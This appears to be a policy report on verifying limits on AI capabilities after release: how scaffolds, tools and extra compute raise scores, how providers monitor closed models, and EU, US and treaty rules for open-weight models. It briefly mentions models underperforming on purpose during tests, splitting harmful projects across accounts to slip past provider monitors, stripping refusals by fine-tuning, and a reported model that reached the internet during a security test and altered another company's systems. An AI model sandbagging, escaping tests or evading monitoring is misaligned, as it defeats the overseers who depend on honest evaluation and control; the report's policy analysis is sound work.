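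The filter is easier to inspect. It takes little compute to run, so inspectors could apply it to a sample of documents and count the errors. This would show them what the filter removes, but not what the model learned from the documents that passed. Inspectors would also have to protect the removed documents, because an attacker could use them as a ready-made collection of dangerous material. Maiwald and colleagues kept theirs private for that reason.

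If the weights are open, the finished model is the only one of these that an outsider can always examine. Asking it questions proves little, because a wrong answer may come from ignorance, from training that hides the knowledge, or from deliberate underperformance. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests fine-tuning as a way to tell missing abilities from suppressed ones. The speed of recovery can help distinguish them. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Glarou and Jaggi, models with unlearned knowledge improved steeply as soon as retraining began, while filtered models improved more gradually. Inspectors could run such a test on a downloaded copy without the developer's permission, whereas weapons inspectors had no such access to missiles.

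The comparison is harder to make for a commercial model. The researchers could tell when a capability had returned because they had also trained an unfiltered version of each model. Few developers would pay to do that for their largest model, so inspectors would need a fixed standard, such as a score that the model must not reach after a given amount of retraining. If inspectors restore a capability for $80, they know that conversion costs no more than that. But spending $80,000 without success would not prove that the capability is out of reach, because someone with a better method may still restore it for less.

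## Tools and extra computing: more capability from an unchanged model

Retraining a filtered model is cheap, but its holder may not need to do it, because they can make the model more capable without changing its weights. Similarly, an unmodified Backfire bomber could fly much further if a tanker refuelled it on the way.

The holder of a model can make it more capable without changing it by giving it tools, such as a search engine (which may bring back knowledge the developer filtered out) or a program that runs code the model writes. The holder can also put the model inside software called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model a task, carries out the actions it chooses, returns the results and continues until the task is finished. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five common parts of a scaffold: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and a step in which the model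 checks its own work. A third method is to allow more computing for each answer, so that the model works longer on one attempt or makes many attempts. Testers usually measure this computing in tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate by translating such improvements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some enhancement, and that reaching the same score without it would take a model trained with compute *C′*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

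*G* = *C′* / *C*

A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. In one example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked one. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

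Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Gain | One-time training cost | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times as much |
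| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| A scaffold that plans, tries and corrects | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05 percent | 200 times |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1 percent | no increase |

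Only the last of these changes the model's weights. Developers now train most leading models to use tools before releasing them, so a user usually just has to connect the tools.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The teams that invent an enhancement tend to test it where it works well. A high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. For one combination of methods in mathematics, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which is hardly believable. The gain also can't be calculated when no amount of training would let the unaided model do a task. A model can't browse the web without a connection to it, for example, so there is no *C′* to calculate. A tool that makes a new kind of harm possible may therefore have no meaningful compute-equivalent gain, which is a problem for a verifier.

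### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) used the same measure on early models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and found a gain of roughly 10 on three science and mathematics tests. Some of that gain came from additional training, so the figure overstates what a user could get from unchanged weights. More recent work has mostly varied the scaffold or the computing budget and compared the scores directly.

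In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on general office and research tasks. Changing the scaffold shifted one model's score on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points when they are counted as failures. One of the scaffolds also had different tools from the others, so better organisation may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Anthropic model tested gained the most on the harder tasks. Starace also cites a 2025 comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming tasks with light preparation and 62.2 percent with thorough preparation.

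Scaffolds have limits. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a scaffold for planning and self-checking roughly doubled weaker models' success rate on the easiest computer tasks, but the hardest tasks stayed hard even for the best models.

Extra computing helps very unevenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

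| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 advanced problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
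| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when testers told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when testers didn't. This difference probably matters for misuse, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked and can let the model try again, whereas someone working on a biological weapon would need a laboratory to check.

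The largest effects have also appeared in hacking. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI concludes that if a score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. On AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

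Extra computing doesn't fully replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models from different ranges of training compute on a science test. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million rather than 111,300). (The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) Returns also diminished in every period the paper covered, and beyond some budget more tokens stopped helping. But Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one popular index falls by a factor of about 73 a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $10,000 of computing today would need about $140 a year from now.

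### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on it, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can use from earlier moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisation that runs the test, explains that the standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and relies on the model to write notes on whatever it will need later. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history so that it still fits. The September version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent for about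 $26,000 on the standard setup and 99.9 percent for about $19,000 on the adapted one.

OpenAI had noticed the effect that summer, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored surprisingly low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to about a sixth of its previous length.

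On the standard setup, a rule restricting every model that scored 80 percent or more would restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Faisal puts at 81.2 percent, but not GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list each model's best score, has Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent. With those scores, the rule would restrict both models, and their order would be reversed. A rule based on a test score therefore has to specify the software and the computing budget as well as the test.

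Naming one standard setup makes scores comparable and easy to check, but the setup may leave out help that every customer already has. The SALT II negotiators had a similar problem when American range estimates for the Backfire left out refuelling. Counting the highest score anyone has obtained with any setup would be closer to SALT II's type rule, but a better scaffold could raise that score after the test. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, restricting a model well before it reaches the level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer needed would vary by subject. Changing the setup made a 30-point difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, while extra computing added almost nothing on HealthBench. ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, since losing track of earlier moves does more damage in a long game than in a short written test.

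### What an inspection of the weights would miss

Inspectors can calculate a fingerprint from a model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. If they record it when they test the model, they can later check whether a copy is the one they tested. That would catch fine-tuning, at least in copies they are shown. But if the holder connects a search engine, installs a better scaffold or raises the token budget, the weights and fingerprint stay the same. Even reading the entire weights file would not reveal these changes, because they are made in other software, possibly on another computer.

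The holder can also undo the conversion before an inspection and repeat it afterwards. The dispute over the Mk 41 launchers in Romania was partly about missing software, and software may be the only difference between a converted and an unconverted AI model. Building a good scaffold takes some skill, and Starace notes that the testing organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. But once a scaffold is built, others can copy it as easily as the weights, and conversion takes only as long as installing it.

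Watching for heavy computing would be an unreliable substitute, because an inspector who saw only electricity use might suspect the wrong user. The better setup for GPT-6 Astra also cost less. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters completed the same programming task with 17,416 tokens under one scaffold and about 2.4 million under another.

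A list of forbidden tools would not help much either, because there are so many tools and a model that can run code can make its own. A monitoring study by AISI covered 177,000 tools for AI agents. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, it wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for individual games. This doesn't require a large company's model. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to a small model that plays the games by writing and running Python.

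When inspectors test an open-weight model for the worst case, they can use the best scaffold and the largest computing budget they can afford, but they can't learn from the test which of the model's thousands of users have connected it to which tools.

### What the provider of a closed model can see and stop

Every request to a closed model passes through its provider's servers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that providers analyse what customers send and receive, restrict risky features and limit how often a customer can use the model. A provider can also release a model gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users and outside developers over the following days.

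The provider has the most control over features it runs itself. OpenAI could stop preserving hidden reasoning for one customer or all of them, and GPT-6 Astra would then presumably do worse on long tasks. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider receives the training data and keeps the finished weights. It can reject suspicious data, and because harmless data can also weaken refusals, it can test the new version before the customer uses it. The provider can also close an account in the middle of a long task.

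The provider has much less control over the customer's own software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's open-source scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's closed model Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. The company was promoting its own product and may have used a different set of games, but the result suggests that customers can get a large improvement without the provider's help. Anthropic would have seen the requests and its model's replies, but not necessarily the program that composed the requests or what it did with the replies.

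A customer can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts or companies, so that no provider sees enough of it to object. Even a suspicious request may be legitimate, since people who repair software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 100 million harmless requests a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Its staff would face 100,000 false alarms a day and perhaps a handful of real attacks. They could ignore most of the alarms or cut off many honest customers, and a provider that depends on those customers has a reason to ignore the alarms.

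A provider's monitoring can help an outside verifier restrain criminals among the customers, since the provider mostly wants the same thing. The verifier could check the monitoring by opening ordinary accounts and sending test requests that it ought to catch. The monitoring is little use for restraining the provider itself, or the government behind it, because the provider's own staff can run the model with any tools and any budget, and the provider decides which records to keep and show. The declarations on sea-launched cruise missiles had the same weakness.

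Access for outside testers helps with part of this problem. McFadyen and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Each result applied to the version Anthropic chose to hand over. Inspectors with access to the servers could use fingerprints to confirm that the model in service is the one they tested. They would still need trustworthy records of the tools and computing budgets that the provider allows, including for its own staff.

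Providers' control over access to closed models also becomes less useful as open models, which anyone can download, catch up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so a customer who loses access to a closed model may have to wait less than a year for an open one of similar ability.

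## Rules for releasing and modifying open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can cut off their access the way the provider of a closed model can. Governments can still make rules for the developer who publishes the weights, the people who modify them, and the companies that host or use them. The European Union has such rules, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. The United States has spent much of 2026 arguing over whether its rules should cover open models.

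### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the European Commission can designate other models.

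The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

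Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the comparison comes down to tokens:

share of original compute ≈ tokens in the modification / tokens in the original training

In *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment on filtered training data, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on about 550 billion tokens and later retrained them on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The share is 300 million / 550 billion, or about 0.05 percent. To reach a third, they would have needed about 183 billion tokens, some 600 times as many. (These models were probably too small for the rule anyway. By a common approximation they took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose only above 10²³.)

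A much richer attacker with a much larger model would also stay below the threshold. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A million dollars, the least OpenAI assumed for an attack on gpt-oss, would then buy about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is about 7 percent of the compute used to train a model that just reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when modifying a model makes someone a provider. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning should not reach that threshold, so a hospital can adapt a model to write medical notes without taking on a model developer's duties. The rule draws on product law, under which a heavily rebuilt product may count as a new one that someone must take responsibility for. A modification above the threshold probably uses a lot of new data, so it is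 reasonable to require a copyright policy and a summary of that data from the modifier. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the new model's risks. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Assigning legal duties by compute is sensible, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals, and connecting the model to better tools takes no training. Similarly, SALT II's definition of a new type of missile covered size and weight but not warheads, so the treaty needed separate rules for warheads.

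The Commission could in principle go further, because the figure of a third is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Someone who strips the refusals from a powerful model might meet that test with almost no compute. The FAQ makes this reading unlikely, since it reserves provider status for exceptional cases above the threshold, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A stricter reading would achieve little against an anonymous hobbyist, because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity" and a person who publishes a converted model under a false name is unlikely to file documentation.

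### What the original developer has to foresee

The duties that could cover a small but dangerous modification fall on the original developer. Developers who release a model as open source still have the systemic-risk duties, which include adversarial testing and assessing the risks from the model's development, release and use. Developers who publish weights know that some users will remove the model's refusals, so a serious assessment should include worst-case testing like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

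The Commission's reasoning supports this. The Commission holds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk, which suggests that it expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But the guidelines don't state this explicitly, and a developer under investigation could dispute it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, explains that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open model after release, and therefore encourages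 safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP is exempt from all of the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it. The threshold does not account for enhancements that users can add. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the threshold, but an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would make it perform on some tasks like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

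Below the threshold, open-source developers are also exempt from most of the documentation requirements. To qualify, they must let people use the model without restrictions, except for terms on attribution and redistribution. A developer whose licence forbids weapons work would apparently lose the exemption. Discouraging such bans probably does little harm to safety, because licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

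### The American dispute over Chinese models

In the United States, the debate at first concerned where models came from. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, to train Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, and reports spread that officials were considering banning American companies from using such models.

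Enforcing a ban on Chinese models would mean checking the developer's nationality, which reveals nothing about what a model can do. The ban would block a harmless Chinese model but allow an American model whose refusals had been removed. Officials would also have to decide how to treat American products built on Chinese models. To find those products, they would have to trace each one to its underlying model, and watermarks can't reliably identify it.

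Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a ban on business use, arguing that it would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, because people who want to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

### The case for open weights

More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July defending open models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose leading products are closed. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

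The signatories' case is partly economic. A start-up, university or public agency can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. Because many companies can adapt and host the same model, they compete with one another as well as with its developer, and customers can keep their own data and change suppliers. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which started as a challenge to tight corporate control and now underlies most of the internet. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but concede that few studies have measured the benefits of open-weight AI itself.

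The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise their responses. Many separate teams will also find more flaws than one company's staff. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a single theft or malfunction can affect all their users at once, and outsiders may not be able to detect it.

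An incident that summer gave this last point some support. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it opened the model to outside developers. With the weights, outsiders could have studied the model without waiting for Meta, though they could not have prevented the incident.

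Thinking Machines also argues for open weights on political grounds. Every model carries its trainers' assumptions and biases, which others can inspect and change if the weights are open. If all strong models were closed, the skill of training them would be concentrated in a few laboratories, and everyone else, including governments, would be less able to understand or regulate the technology. Openness also helps verification, because inspectors can test an open model without its developer's permission.

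These arguments are strong, and there are few good objections to them for models without dangerous capabilities. Amodei agrees with much of the letter and calls such models a public good. The signatories concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They and Amodei mainly disagree about whether wide access to a dangerous capability helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

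The comparison with open-source software is probably much more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons. A defender with a good model can find a software flaw and repair it, sometimes before anybody exploits it. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and a better model speeds up only some of that work.

### Testing without a ban

Anthropic proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, partly to limit the training of models that American law doesn't cover.

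MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a similar proposal and answers two objections. The first is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. He replies that fine-tuning and distillation can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards from closed models. This reply is rather weak, because the provider of a closed model can monitor the fine-tuning and withdraw the fine-tuned model, and worst-case testing answers the objection better.

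The second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a model that fails. The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, points out that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He notes that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. His reply is fairly convincing for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them, but not for a model that fits on a home computer. A ban imposed after such a model was published would come too late for the copies already downloaded.

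Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that export controls can work only at the right choke points. One such point is computing power. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop foreign users from getting around chip restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule may slow the training of new models, but it will hardly stop anyone from fine-tuning an existing one.

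#### The White House framework

President Trump set up the American government's testing programme through an executive order he signed in early June 2026. Developers can give officials early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests. The programme is voluntary, and *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a clause in the order that rules out any mandatory licence for new models. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls or some other penalty.

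Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and gave the government 30 days to review a model before release. It stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release.

The exclusion made practical sense for Chinese models because a voluntary programme depends on cooperation. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the programme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, another Chinese model. But the exclusion also applied to American developers. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that had broken out of its test, and MacCarthy points out that this decision alone would have exempted the new model from review. The odd result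 is that the government would have reviewed models that a provider can still correct after release, but not those that nobody can recall.

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the capabilities of the leading closed ones.

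Whether it has done so is unclear, because the framework is secret. The White House finalised it in August and had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the things the public did not know. In between, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them. The industry evidently still thinks restrictions are possible, since on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access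 to open-weight AI models*).

### Staged release

Thinking Machines and the Centre for Future Generations both propose widening access to a model in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. In Thinking Machines' version, a developer first lets a small group use the model on its own servers, then allows monitored public access, and may eventually publish the weights. Selected defenders get access first so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations in this way before the public could use it.

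Thinking Machines places hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider keeps the weights, as a stage between ordinary access and open weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The stage is still useful because customers get most of the benefits of an open model while the provider stays in control. Selected safety researchers could also examine the model's inner workings and how dangerous it becomes without its safeguards.

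Özcan and colleagues would leave most models fully open and restrict only those above agreed risk thresholds. They suggest letting credentialed researchers download the weights of restricted models, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with sensitive records. Other researchers could use the models in a sandbox, a closed environment where they cannot download the weights. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods. Thinking Machines' proposal leaves these decisions to the developer, and the company has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how to measure defenders' readiness.

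The table compares staged release with the other rules.

| Rule | What the check covers | Timing | Who checks | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | compute used for the modification | when the modifier puts the result on the market | the modifier, then the Commission | only above a third of the original compute |
| EU systemic-risk duties | risks of the original model | before and after release | the developer, then the Commission | only as far as the developer foresees them |
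| Ban on Chinese models | the developer's nationality | before an American company uses the model | US government | unclear for products built on Chinese models |
| White House framework, early August | capabilities of closed models, chiefly in hacking | during the 30 days before release | US government | none, since it left out open models |
| Mandatory testing | hacking, biology and alignment | before release | not specified | only if testers remove the safeguards first |
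| Staged release | signs of misuse, readiness of defenders | before each widening of access | the developer, perhaps with a safety institute | yes while the developer hosts the model, no afterwards |

Staged release works like the notice period in a treaty, because defenders can prepare while the developer still controls the model. Since a released model can be converted almost immediately, the notice period has to be longer than the time defenders need to respond. A few months may be enough to repair the most important software, but if a biological threat takes years to counter, the developer would have to wait years before releasing the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe to release this way.

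Verified downloads are risky because a single leak makes the weights public. If each approved researcher has a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing the weights to a thief or passing them on, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10 percent with 100 researchers and 63 percent with 1,000. A sandbox avoids most of this risk because the weights stay in one place, but researchers can do less with the model there.

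A developer that waits also has no control over its competitors. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that by that July DeepSeek's R1, an open model from a Chinese company, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was before publishing the weights.

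## Proposed international agreements on AI and how they treat modified models

Most proposals for an international standard start with the United States and China, which lead in AI. Three recent designs would have the two countries limit their most advanced AI, or at least declare large training runs in advance. All three cover the building of new models better than the modification of existing ones.

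### A ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until they can do so safely. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI. The draft sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP).

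| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | prohibited |
| Any run between 10²² FLOP and the relevant ban | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | no report, approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is below the compute used to train several 2025 models. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

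To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's account. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let the chips run models but, with the methods of 2025, not train large ones. For training runs that need approval, the operator would have to show inspectors the training code and data.

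#### Fine-tuning below the thresholds

The draft counts fine-tuning as training, but small fine-tuning runs use far too little compute to reach any of its thresholds. The longest retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/800 of the amount that triggers a report. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less compute. The owner of 16 H100s could do either within about an hour without breaking the training limits or having to tell anyone.

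The draft does cover the most ambitious modifications. The million-dollar attack calculated earlier for the European rule would use about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the draft's limit on further training. At the same chip prices, an attacker would have to report any run costing more than about $14,000 and could not legally spend more than about $140,000 on one. These thresholds are much stricter than the European one-third rule, which for gpt-oss-120b would apply only above about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

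However, an owner could exceed the limit on further training using chips that inspectors don't monitor. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which they consider impractically slow. At the same speed, the chips would reach the 10²³ limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's technical body might have to reduce the permitted cluster to eight chips, but that would only extend the time to about five months.

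#### Models that people already have

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from using those with public weights, so their draft agreement lets people keep using them and prohibits only large modifications.

That choice was reasonable if, as they assumed, the models of August 2025 were not yet very dangerous to run. They warn that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a treaty has to control the use of models as well as their training, which is much more intrusive. Their assumption is weaker now that Mythos Preview can write working attacks on software and open models are close behind.

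The draft is also weak against better tools and scaffolds, because its training limits don't apply to changes that don't alter the weights. The technical body would watch for new ways to make old models more capable, and could lower the training thresholds in response. But a lower threshold wouldn't restrict an old model already connected to a better scaffold.

#### Research and inspections

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 81 times as much. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which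 makes these checks more practical. The same checks would not stop people from removing a model's refusals, because that takes little skill.

If a government suspected another country of hiding a site, that country would have to open it within 24 hours of an inspection order, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve the order unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to restrain these two countries, although each could still use its intelligence services and whistleblowers to monitor the other.

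### A minimum breakout time

The September 2026 essay that proposed a minimum AI breakout time defines a dangerous capability as AI that can improve itself without any human help, or that enables biological attacks on people. Breakout time depends on both the strongest permitted models and the number of chips each organisation holds, so an authority overseeing the pause would have to monitor both. For example, the essay suggests that a stronger permitted model might be acceptable if everyone held half as many chips.

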